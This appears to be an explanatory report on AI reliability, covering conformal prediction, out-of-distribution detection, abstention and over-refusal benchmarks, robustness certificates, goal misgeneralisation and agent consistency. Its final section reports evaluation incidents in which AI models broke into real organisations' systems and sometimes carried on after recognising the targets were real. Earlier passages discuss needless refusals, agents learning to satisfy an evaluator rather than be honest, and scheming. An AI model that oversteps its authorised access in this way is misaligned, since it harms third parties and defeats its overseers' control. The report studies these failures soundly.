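Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a guarantee about how often it leaves out the right answer. Instead of one class, it gives a set of classes. The developer needs calibration data, which are labelled cases that played no part in training, and a score for how badly each case fits its right answer, such as 1 minus the confidence in the right class. With *n* calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the *k*th smallest score, where

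*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.95, so the developer takes the 950th smallest score. If this score is 0.80, the set for a new object contains every class with a confidence of at least 20%. For example, if the program gives an object a confidence of 60% for phone, 30% for umbrella and 10% for weapon, the set is "phone or umbrella". A simple rule for abstention is to pass the object to a person unless the set contains exactly one class.

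If the new case and the 999 calibration cases all come from the same source and their order carries no information, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 95% probability of being among the 950 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer. Ties can only raise this probability. The guarantee holds for any type of classifier, even a bad one, though a bad one's sets will be large.

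The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. For a single calibration sample of 999 cases, the true figure will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.3%.

The guarantee means that about 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, but the error rate among sets with a single answer can be higher than 5%. If 300 of the sets contain several classes and all 300 include the right one, the 50 errors are all among the other 700, an error rate of 7.1%.

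The average can also hide failures on the cases that matter. Only about one judgement in 73 million at the school concerns a weapon, so a program could leave "weapon" out of every set and still be right far more than 95% of the time. The developer should therefore calibrate on weapons separately. Applying the same rule to 999 different staged weapons ensures that the set will include "weapon" for at least 95% of weapons filmed under the same conditions.

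A shift breaks the guarantee because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose 5% of weapons score above the cut-off at noon, when the developer calibrates, but 20% do at dusk. At dusk, the sets then include "weapon" for only 80% of weapons, and the calculation doesn't reveal the drop. If the developer knows exactly how the mix of inputs has changed, giving some calibration cases more weight can restore the guarantee, but this seldom helps when a condition is new to the system, such as the first snowfall.

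An unrelated input may have no right answer to include. If the only classes are weapon, phone and umbrella, every set is wrong for a lunchbox. The developer can apply the same quantile rule to distances from the training data, which limits needless referrals of familiar inputs to 5% but sets no limit on how many unfamiliar inputs get through.

### Can a system learn what it has never seen?

A detector trained only on familiar data has to recognise unfamiliar inputs without having seen any examples of them. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when this is possible and proved that in several settings no learning method can guarantee it.

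*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses a condition that must hold if detection is learnable. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, then

lowest overall error = (1 − π) × lowest error on familiar inputs + π × lowest error on unfamiliar inputs

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a dark shape in fog could be either. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that declines everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But any single detector must accept or decline the shape, and will sometimes be wrong. The best choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the training data can't show because they contain only familiar ones.

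Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. In one setting in the 2024 paper, a method can learn detection only if its possible classifiers include every way of dividing up the inputs, except perhaps the one that declines everything. A fixed-size network can't represent every way of dividing up all possible photographs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these impossibility results are highly pessimistic, whereas detection works reasonably well in practice. The strict definition of learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough in every case. A weaker definition lets the number depend on the case, which makes several of the impossible problems learnable. This answers the theory, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when there are enough data.

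Li and colleagues make a more practical objection, that a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. A network they trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals overlapped almost completely.

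Li and colleagues argue that feature-based detectors check whether an input has unusual features, and confidence-based detectors check whether the classifier is unsure which class to choose, but neither checks whether the input comes from a different source. A classifier can be unsure about a familiar photograph that shows two objects and very confident about an unfamiliar one. When they compared familiar images that had several correct labels with unfamiliar images, confidence-based scores had an AUC of only about 60%.

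A linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images served as an "oracle" to estimate how much better any detector could do. It could not fully separate the hardest collection of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet data, its AUC was more than 5 percentage points below 100%. The best ordinary detectors did clearly worse than the oracle because they couldn't tell which features mattered. Choosing the most useful features improved the Mahalanobis method by over 10 percentage points on average, but features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

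Modelling the familiar data more accurately does not solve this. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks them better, because it assigns lower likelihoods to larger values. Calculating the chance that an input is unfamiliar also requires information about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

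Defenders of detection methods can point to progress. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested six methods on photographs of plant diseases and found that energy training improved detection without reducing accuracy on familiar images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* shows that a benchmark mistake can explain an apparent failure. It also found a gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle, and describes its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues. A detector can also be useful without answering the question Li and colleagues pose, since checking whether the classifier is unsure makes sense if the aim is to avoid wrong judgements.

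The evidence supports a limited use of detectors. They can catch many inputs that are very different from the training data, such as static or a black picture, but they are much less reliable for a new object that resembles a weapon, which is the case the school worries about most. Li and colleagues also advise developers to decide whether the system should detect a change or work correctly despite it. The school should want the program to work correctly despite snow, dusk and new uniforms.

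### When a language model should not answer

A language model can say "I don't know" without a separate detector, but it has to recognise when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, a false premise or an unclear meaning, while others depended on opinion, recent events or a missing fact. One question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give her, without stating her weight.

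The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions to which the model gave no definite answer. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average recall.

Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, in a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is supposed to help. The models often invented the missing fact and calculated an answer from it. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

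The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but still fail to decline unsolvable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training causes this by rewarding only correct final answers, and never rewarding a model for declining. This explanation is plausible and fits results from one series of models released at successive stages of training, in which recall fell after the stage that used such rewards.

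The benchmark used another language model to decide whether each reply counted as abstention, and that model agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The direct comparison of reasoning and ordinary models covers just two pairs, and OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced the leading ones, so the scores don't show how often a model from 2026 will decline. Readers can easily repeat the test by taking a question that a model answers correctly, removing a fact needed to answer it, and asking again.

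Kirichenko and colleagues raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models by adding instructions that described when not to answer. The language model that screens the school's alerts could likewise be instructed to pass an alert to a guard, rather than judge it, when the description doesn't include the object's size or shape.

### Needless refusal

A model that declines every question has perfect recall but is useless. AbstentionBench therefore also measures precision, the share of refusals that were justified. Precision was generally high, and the added instructions did not reduce it much. In these tests, answering too readily was a bigger problem than refusing too often.

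A model with high precision on a benchmark can still refuse mostly reasonable questions in use, because precision depends on the mix of cases, as it does for the school's alerts. Half of the questions in the benchmark's altered mathematics sets are unanswerable. Suppose a model declines 75% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. Among 500 of each, it makes 375 justified refusals and 25 needless ones, a precision of about 94%. If only 20 questions in 1,000 are unanswerable, it makes 15 justified refusals and 49 needless ones, and precision falls to about 23%.

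A developer should report both the share of answerable questions that the system declines and the share of unanswerable questions that it answers, because these rates don't depend on the mix of the two kinds in the test. Some of the answerable questions should look unanswerable, such as one that omits the colour of a trumpet case but gives everything needed to identify it. A model that has learned to decline whenever any detail is missing will wrongly decline these.

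The harm from a needless refusal depends on what happens next. When the school's program refuses to judge a clear picture of an umbrella and passes it to a guard, the guard loses five seconds. But if this happens 10,000 times a day, the guards will stop looking carefully and may give a justified referral no more attention than the rest.

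## Proving how far an output can change

Tests and detectors show how often a system fails on a sample of inputs. Sometimes a developer can also prove that the output cannot change while the input stays within a stated range. Such a proof is called a certificate. For the school's program, a certificate might guarantee that one photograph of an umbrella will still be labelled "harmless" as long as no value in the image changes by more than one grey level out of 255.

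Testing cannot prove how far a model's output can change, because there are too many possible inputs to try. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each can go down by one, stay the same or go up by one, the number of possible images has about 72,000 digits.

A certificate proves that an output is stable, but the output may still be wrong. If the program mistakes a lunchbox for a weapon, a developer may be able to prove that every slightly altered picture of the lunchbox will also cause an alert. The proof covers only changes to the original photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

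### Bounding every unit

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input instead of a single value. Software then works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could produce. Take one unit with two inputs:

*y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 0.5)

Suppose *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is lowest when *a* is smallest and *b* is largest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. It is highest when *a* is largest and *b* is smallest, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6. Both results are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and *y* always lies between 1.0 and 1.6.

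The software repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score for "harmless" is above the highest possible score for "weapon", the developer has a certificate.

The ranges become too wide because the method ignores that different units share inputs. Suppose a second unit computes *z* = ReLU(2*a* + *b*), which lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and the next layer computes *y* − *z*. Interval arithmetic puts the result between 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. But *y* − *z* equals 0.5 − 2*b*, so it really lies between −0.1 and 0.3. To reach −0.5, *a* would have to be 0.4 in one unit and 0.6 in the other. The range is already three times as wide as it should be, and in a deep network the excess grows until the ranges for the class scores overlap and the method can't prove that the network is stable, even if it is.

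Modern verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. When they subtract *z* from *y*, the terms in *a* cancel. The formulas are exact if each ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the range. If a ReLU's input *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines. The upper line is (*x* + 1) / 2, which is 0.5 too high at *x* = 0. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the verifier adjusts the slope to get the tightest final bounds.

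If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two, with one undecided unit on in one half and off in the other, and tries to prove each half. This is called branch and bound. Twenty undecided units could produce more than a million combinations, so it matters a great deal which unit the verifier splits first.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, requires no knowledge of the network's internals. The developer adds random noise to every value in an image, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the original network.

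Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at least a share *p* of noisy copies get the label "harmless". Somebody then alters the image by a distance *r*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its values. The proof gives a lower limit on the share of noisy copies of the altered image that would get the same label.

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. Altering the image moves the whole cloud by *r*.

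2. In the worst case, the network places its "harmless" answers where the move loses as many of them as possible. By a result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the move, with "harmless" on the side that the cloud is leaving.

3. Only the distance in the direction of the move now matters, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve. Write Φ(*t*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. For a share *p* to be on the "harmless" side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the original image.

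4. After the move, the boundary is closer by *r*, and the share of "harmless" answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). "Harmless" still wins the vote as long as this is more than half, which means that *r* must be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

The certified radius is therefore

*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With noise of 0.5 and a share of at least 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The developer has to estimate *p* from a sample. By the 3 / *n* rule for tests without failures, 300 noisy copies that all get the same label are enough to claim with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. The certificate is therefore only very likely to hold, while interval bounds are certain. Even 100,000 copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about 2.0. Testing 300 copies of each of the school's 200,000 objects a day would mean running the network 60 million times a day.

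### How little a radius of 1.16 covers

If every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by the same amount, the distance is about 388 (√150,528) times that amount. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows each value to change by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three quarters of one grey level in 255, which nobody would notice. The radius doesn't cover a single pixel changing from black to white, because its three colour values each change by 1, a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

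Ordinary changes at the school are much larger. These are rough, invented examples:

| Change | Distance | Multiple of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera makes every value 0.02 higher | 7.8 | 7 |
| A crisp packet covers 40 by 40 pixels and changes each value by 0.3 | 20.8 | 18 |
| Light fog makes every value 0.1 higher | 38.8 | 33 |

The program may still handle all three correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence either way. More noise would increase the radius. But to cover the fog with the same share of 0.99, the noise would need a standard deviation of almost 17 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, enough to hide everything in the picture.

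Small radii are more useful against adversarial examples. For accidental changes, the developer needs a range that describes what actually happens to the image.

### Certifying movement, light and wording

A verifier can cover much larger changes if a few physical quantities describe them. In the fog example, all the brightened images depend on one number between 0 and 0.1, so the verifier has one unknown instead of 150,528. For rotation, the unknown is the angle. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of requiring a network to keep the same label for a picture of a car rotated by up to five degrees.

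Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how current verifiers perform on such problems. Each verifier receives a network and a statement about it, and has to find a proof or a counterexample before time runs out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It produced these results on three sets of problems with realistic changes:

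| Change | Parameters in the networks | Statements | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camera moves or turns slightly indoors | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits slant to one side | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 | 64 | 8 |
| Somebody rewords a sentence | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The camera results cover only movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, and a slammed door would probably move the school's camera further than that.

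A second neural network generates the slanted digits, and the proof covers only the images this network can produce. If the network generates slanted digits poorly, the classifier may still fail on real ones.

For the sentences, the benchmark's designers changed letters and words and had a language model write paraphrases. Another model turned each version into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. One of the two classifiers recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Most points in a box don't correspond to a real sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be points that no wording could produce. A proof also doesn't cover paraphrases that fall outside the box.

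### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it, which covered changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. Even a small language model with seven billion parameters is about 50 times as large as VGGNet-16.

A network's design, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. Two vision transformers in the competition had only about 70,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of 200 statements about them, even though no pixel value could change by more than one grey level. The success rate might be higher on ordinary images, because the benchmark's designers had removed the easiest statements. ISO identifies self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine different parts of its input, as the hardest part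 of a transformer to verify.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed networks trained in this way on small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to two grey levels, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and a verifier could certify 66.0%. With changes of up to eight grey levels, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could certify 35.5%.

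A verifier can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. α,β-CROWN received one penalty and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT received 94. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 statements about the vision transformers, far more than the winner, and earned full marks. But the designers had removed the statements for which they could find counterexamples, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. ACT also received penalties on two other benchmarks, so there is some reason to doubt its perfect score.

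Vibecheck, which two developers built over two months using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second. It scored 97% of the winner's points and received no penalties. The true answer to many of the statements is unknown, however, so the lack of penalties doesn't prove that the program has no errors. The organisers hope that verifiers will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check.

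Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and near a class boundary a rounding error can change the label.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series separates proofs from statistical evidence, and Part 2, published in 2023, covers proofs. The developer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement in the same terms and applies a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

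For a stability requirement, ISO says the developer must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property that should hold. The property must hold for every input in the range, not only for the examples in a test set. To compare two networks, a developer must use the same task, range and requirement for both.

The standard also covers sensitivity, which is how much the output varies, and reachability, which is whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a forbidden state such as a collision. A fourth property, relevance, concerns which inputs influence the output most. At the school, a developer could require the most influential pixels to lie on the object instead of the pupil's arm, which would help expose a shortcut. ISO warns that experts may disagree about such results and suggests a vote as one way to decide.

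Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, is less precise in its requirements and has a broader scope. ISO asks the developer to document the intended domain, the kind of robustness being tested and, where the method needs it, the expected response to each perturbation. One method estimates the probability that a random change within a given range will break the requirement, and compares it with a limit the developer set beforehand.

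If the developer makes 300 random changes to the umbrella picture and the label never changes, this supports the claim that fewer than about 1% of such changes alter the label. A certificate would show that none do. The sampling result may be good enough for dust and camera noise, but not against an attacker. Unlike certification, sampling works on networks too large to verify and on changes as big as fog.

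Part 3 was still a draft in June 2026, when ISO listed it as under development with voting closed. The Serbian standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. Until ISO publishes the final text, the requirements may change, and a developer can't claim to comply with a finished standard.

### When a proof is worth the cost

Proofs are most practical when the network is small, only a few inputs vary and each input has a physical meaning with a known range. An engineer can justify a range such as "speed between 100 and 200 metres per second", but nobody can say which combinations of 150,528 pixel values show a foggy corridor. A requirement on physical inputs can also cover every situation in the range, rather than only inputs close to one recorded example.

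The classic test is ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network has only 300 units and recommends turns from five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. In the original work, some of the 186 checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers completed all of them with less than two minutes for each check, proving 139 and refuting 47.

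Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied an example from its own engineering. Its three networks, which have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, use sensor readings taken over a period of flight to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. An overestimate could leave a worn part in service, and an underestimate wastes money on early replacement.

The company wrote requirements of three kinds. The estimate must stay within limits when between two and 16 of the readings are off by 5% to 40%. It must move in the right direction when readings shift steadily, so that signs of more wear don't produce a longer estimated life. And when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a range engineers expect. Several verifiers settled all 62 statements, proving 45 and refuting 17. Each refutation gives the engineers a specific set of readings that makes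 the network fail, which they can examine or use in training. The networks are a realistic example for future aircraft, but they aren't evidence that a certified one is already flying.

The school's image classifier is a poor candidate for this kind of proof, but another part of the system might be a better one. Suppose a small network decides whether to alert staff, based on the weapon score, the object's size, the light level and the number of consecutive frames showing the object. The developer could try to prove that raising the weapon score never cancels an alert when the other three inputs stay the same. With only four inputs, a verifier might settle this in seconds, and a counterexample would reveal a fault that staff might otherwise discover only when a real gun appeared.

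## Unintended actions by agents in unfamiliar circumstances

An agent works in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser, a database or the controls of a door, so it can act as well as answer. A guard can ignore the label when a classifier mislabels a lunchbox, but nobody can take back a call that an agent has already made to the police.

Suppose the school lets the language model that screens its alerts act on them too. The model can now view the footage, message staff, close an alert, lock the outer doors and call the police. Calling the police about a crisp packet would be unintended behaviour, which is any action that neither the developers nor the users asked for or wanted.

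Two faults could lead to that call. The agent might be competently pursuing a goal that isn't the school's, in which case it would probably make the same call each time it received the same footage. Or it might be acting incoherently and close the alert on a second run. Repeating the test exposes incoherence but can miss a wrong goal, because an agent pursuing one can behave consistently.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

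The standard demonstration uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play it. This method adjusts an agent so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

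In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in unfamiliar conditions but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that blunders into an obstacle has a different problem, a lack of ability, which is usually less dangerous because the agent cannot accomplish much.

A count of collected coins can suggest partial success even when the agent isn't seeking the coins. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It collected coins that happened to be in its way and ran past the others.

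More training on the same levels would not have helped. Write *R*(τ) for the reward that a complete run τ earns for the coin, and *R*′(τ) for what it would earn if the designers rewarded reaching the end instead. While the coin is always at the end,

*R*(τ) = *R*′(τ) for every run in training.

Every version of the agent therefore gets the same average reward under both goals, so the training software makes the same adjustments whichever goal the designers intended. The outcome depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and running right doesn't require recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that rely on simpler features or provide reward more often.

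It is hard to predict which goal an agent will pursue in unfamiliar circumstances. In one maze, an agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had never determined whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

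The same ambiguity arises when people supply the reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator instead of to be honest, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training. At the school, suppose a guard looked at every alert in the trial before the agent closed it. The goals "get the alert closed" and "get a person to check the object" would then fit the trial equally well, but they would lead to different actions the first time the guard's radio failed.

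As with shortcuts, the remedy is to train on cases where the two goals require different actions, and sometimes a few are enough. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results in Langosco's experiment. If an agent that always runs right misses half of those coins, it loses only 1% of the available reward. The training software can use that loss to correct the agent, even though a person checking the average score might overlook it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. The agent's behaviour in the first maze was harder to fix, because it kept heading for the usual corner until the goal's position varied over quite a large area.

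A developer can also make the training software look for such cases. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method based on regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own. An agent that always runs right has a regret of 0 when the coin is at the end and 10 when it misses a coin elsewhere, so a method that tries to minimize the largest regret will concentrate on levels where the agent misses the coin. This only works if the level generator can produce such levels, so in the school example somebody still has to think of the broken radio.

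### Errors that follow no goal

Other failures are more haphazard. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies from run to run. Several of them had also worked on the fruit-counting test. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

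Suppose two agents each handle ten kinds of alert, and each agent is right in half of its runs. The first always handles five kinds correctly and always gets the other five wrong. The second is right half the time on every kind. If a run scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, an agent with success rate *p* on one kind of alert has

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

where the terms on the right are the squared bias and the variance. Averaged over the ten kinds, the first agent's error of 0.5 is all bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. The second agent's error is 0.25 bias and 0.25 variance, which makes its error-incoherence 50%.

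The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI risk, and SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software and automatic tests check the result. In most experiments, each model attempted every question at least 30 times.

As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. This could reflect difficulty, since harder questions take longer. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

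Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though this trend was noisy. Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics object most strongly to that prediction. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM argues that the paper's measure, error-incoherence, has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.15 to 0.001 and its variance from 0.05 to 0.009, its total error drops from 20% to 1%, but its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 90%. RobertM also points out that in most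 of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew.

One of the researchers agreed with some of these points, saying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. RobertM also complained that the paper assumes models won't scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, its senior author, disagreed, arguing that a scheming model would consistently produce the same unwanted outcome, which would count as bias.

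A separate post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the comparison between short and long attempts. For many questions, perhaps only one or two answers can be justified in a few lines, while several can be justified at length. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

The paper gives useful evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent errors. It gives much less evidence about how common wrong goals are, because its tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no meaningful flaw in what they rewarded. Similarly, an experiment that never moves the coin can't show whether an agent would run past it in a new position. Hägele and colleagues expect badly specified objectives, where they exist, to cause most of the error in very capable models.

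Distinguishing bias from variance still helps a developer choose a remedy. Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias, as the researchers confirmed with o4-mini. If squared bias and variance are both 0.10, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.11. An agent can average proposals before it acts, but it can't repeat an action such as a phone call and average the results.

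### How small failure rates add up

If an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in eight runs out of eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Researchers call the chance of succeeding in all *k* runs pass^*k*. It is easily confused with pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, which for the same agent over eight runs is 99.999999%.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 successes in 8 | 50 in 50 | 200 in 200 |
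|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The last column represents a day at the school with the version of the program that raises 200 false alerts. An agent that handles 99% of alerts correctly would get through about one day in seven without a mistake. The same calculation applies to a single task in which every step has to succeed, though an agent that detects an error can sometimes correct it.

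An average success rate doesn't determine pass^*k*, because the runs may not be independent. If an agent always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, its average is also 90%, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of tasks. The school could use that agent by giving the tenth kind of task to a person, which wouldn't work if the agent failed at random.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

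Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They defined twelve measures in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences.

| Group | What the measures cover | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar mix of actions, similar order of actions, similar cost | Five runs of every task |
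| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded | Injected faults with a probability of 20%, altered formats, five paraphrases |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the success rate, confidence that separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Had a language model check the record of each run |

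The outcome consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. Five successes in five runs give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1 because its outcomes are perfectly consistent, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

The robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 72% gives a ratio of 0.9. Like the averages in the pseudo-word experiment, this ratio does not show gains and losses that cancel out.

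The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

Over those 24 months, accuracy rose much more than reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models' confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules. But they remained inconsistent from run to run, and on GAIA their confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than before. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

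Most models coped well with failing tools, but some did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. This is surprising because a failing tool is a bigger disturbance than a change in wording. NoisyBench found another everyday weakness in agents, which normally did better than plain models but did worse than them when irrelevant text was added.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, and an example shows why. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 5% of tasks scores 0.9875. An agent that commits the most serious violations (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores higher, at 0.99, although a school would surely prefer the first agent.

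The evidence covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and companies have released newer models since. Still, it is a good reason not to infer from a higher benchmark score that an agent will behave consistently.

### When the circumstances were not as assumed

In July 2026, two organisations found that agents had acted on the real world during cybersecurity tests in which their task was to break into simulated systems. Both cases show what can happen when a capable, persistent agent works under a false assumption. Because the agents' task was to break into systems, the cases don't show what an office assistant would do.

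Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained such unauthorised access. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems.

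The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but carried on, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that everything around it was staged. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic hopes that this reflects progress but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

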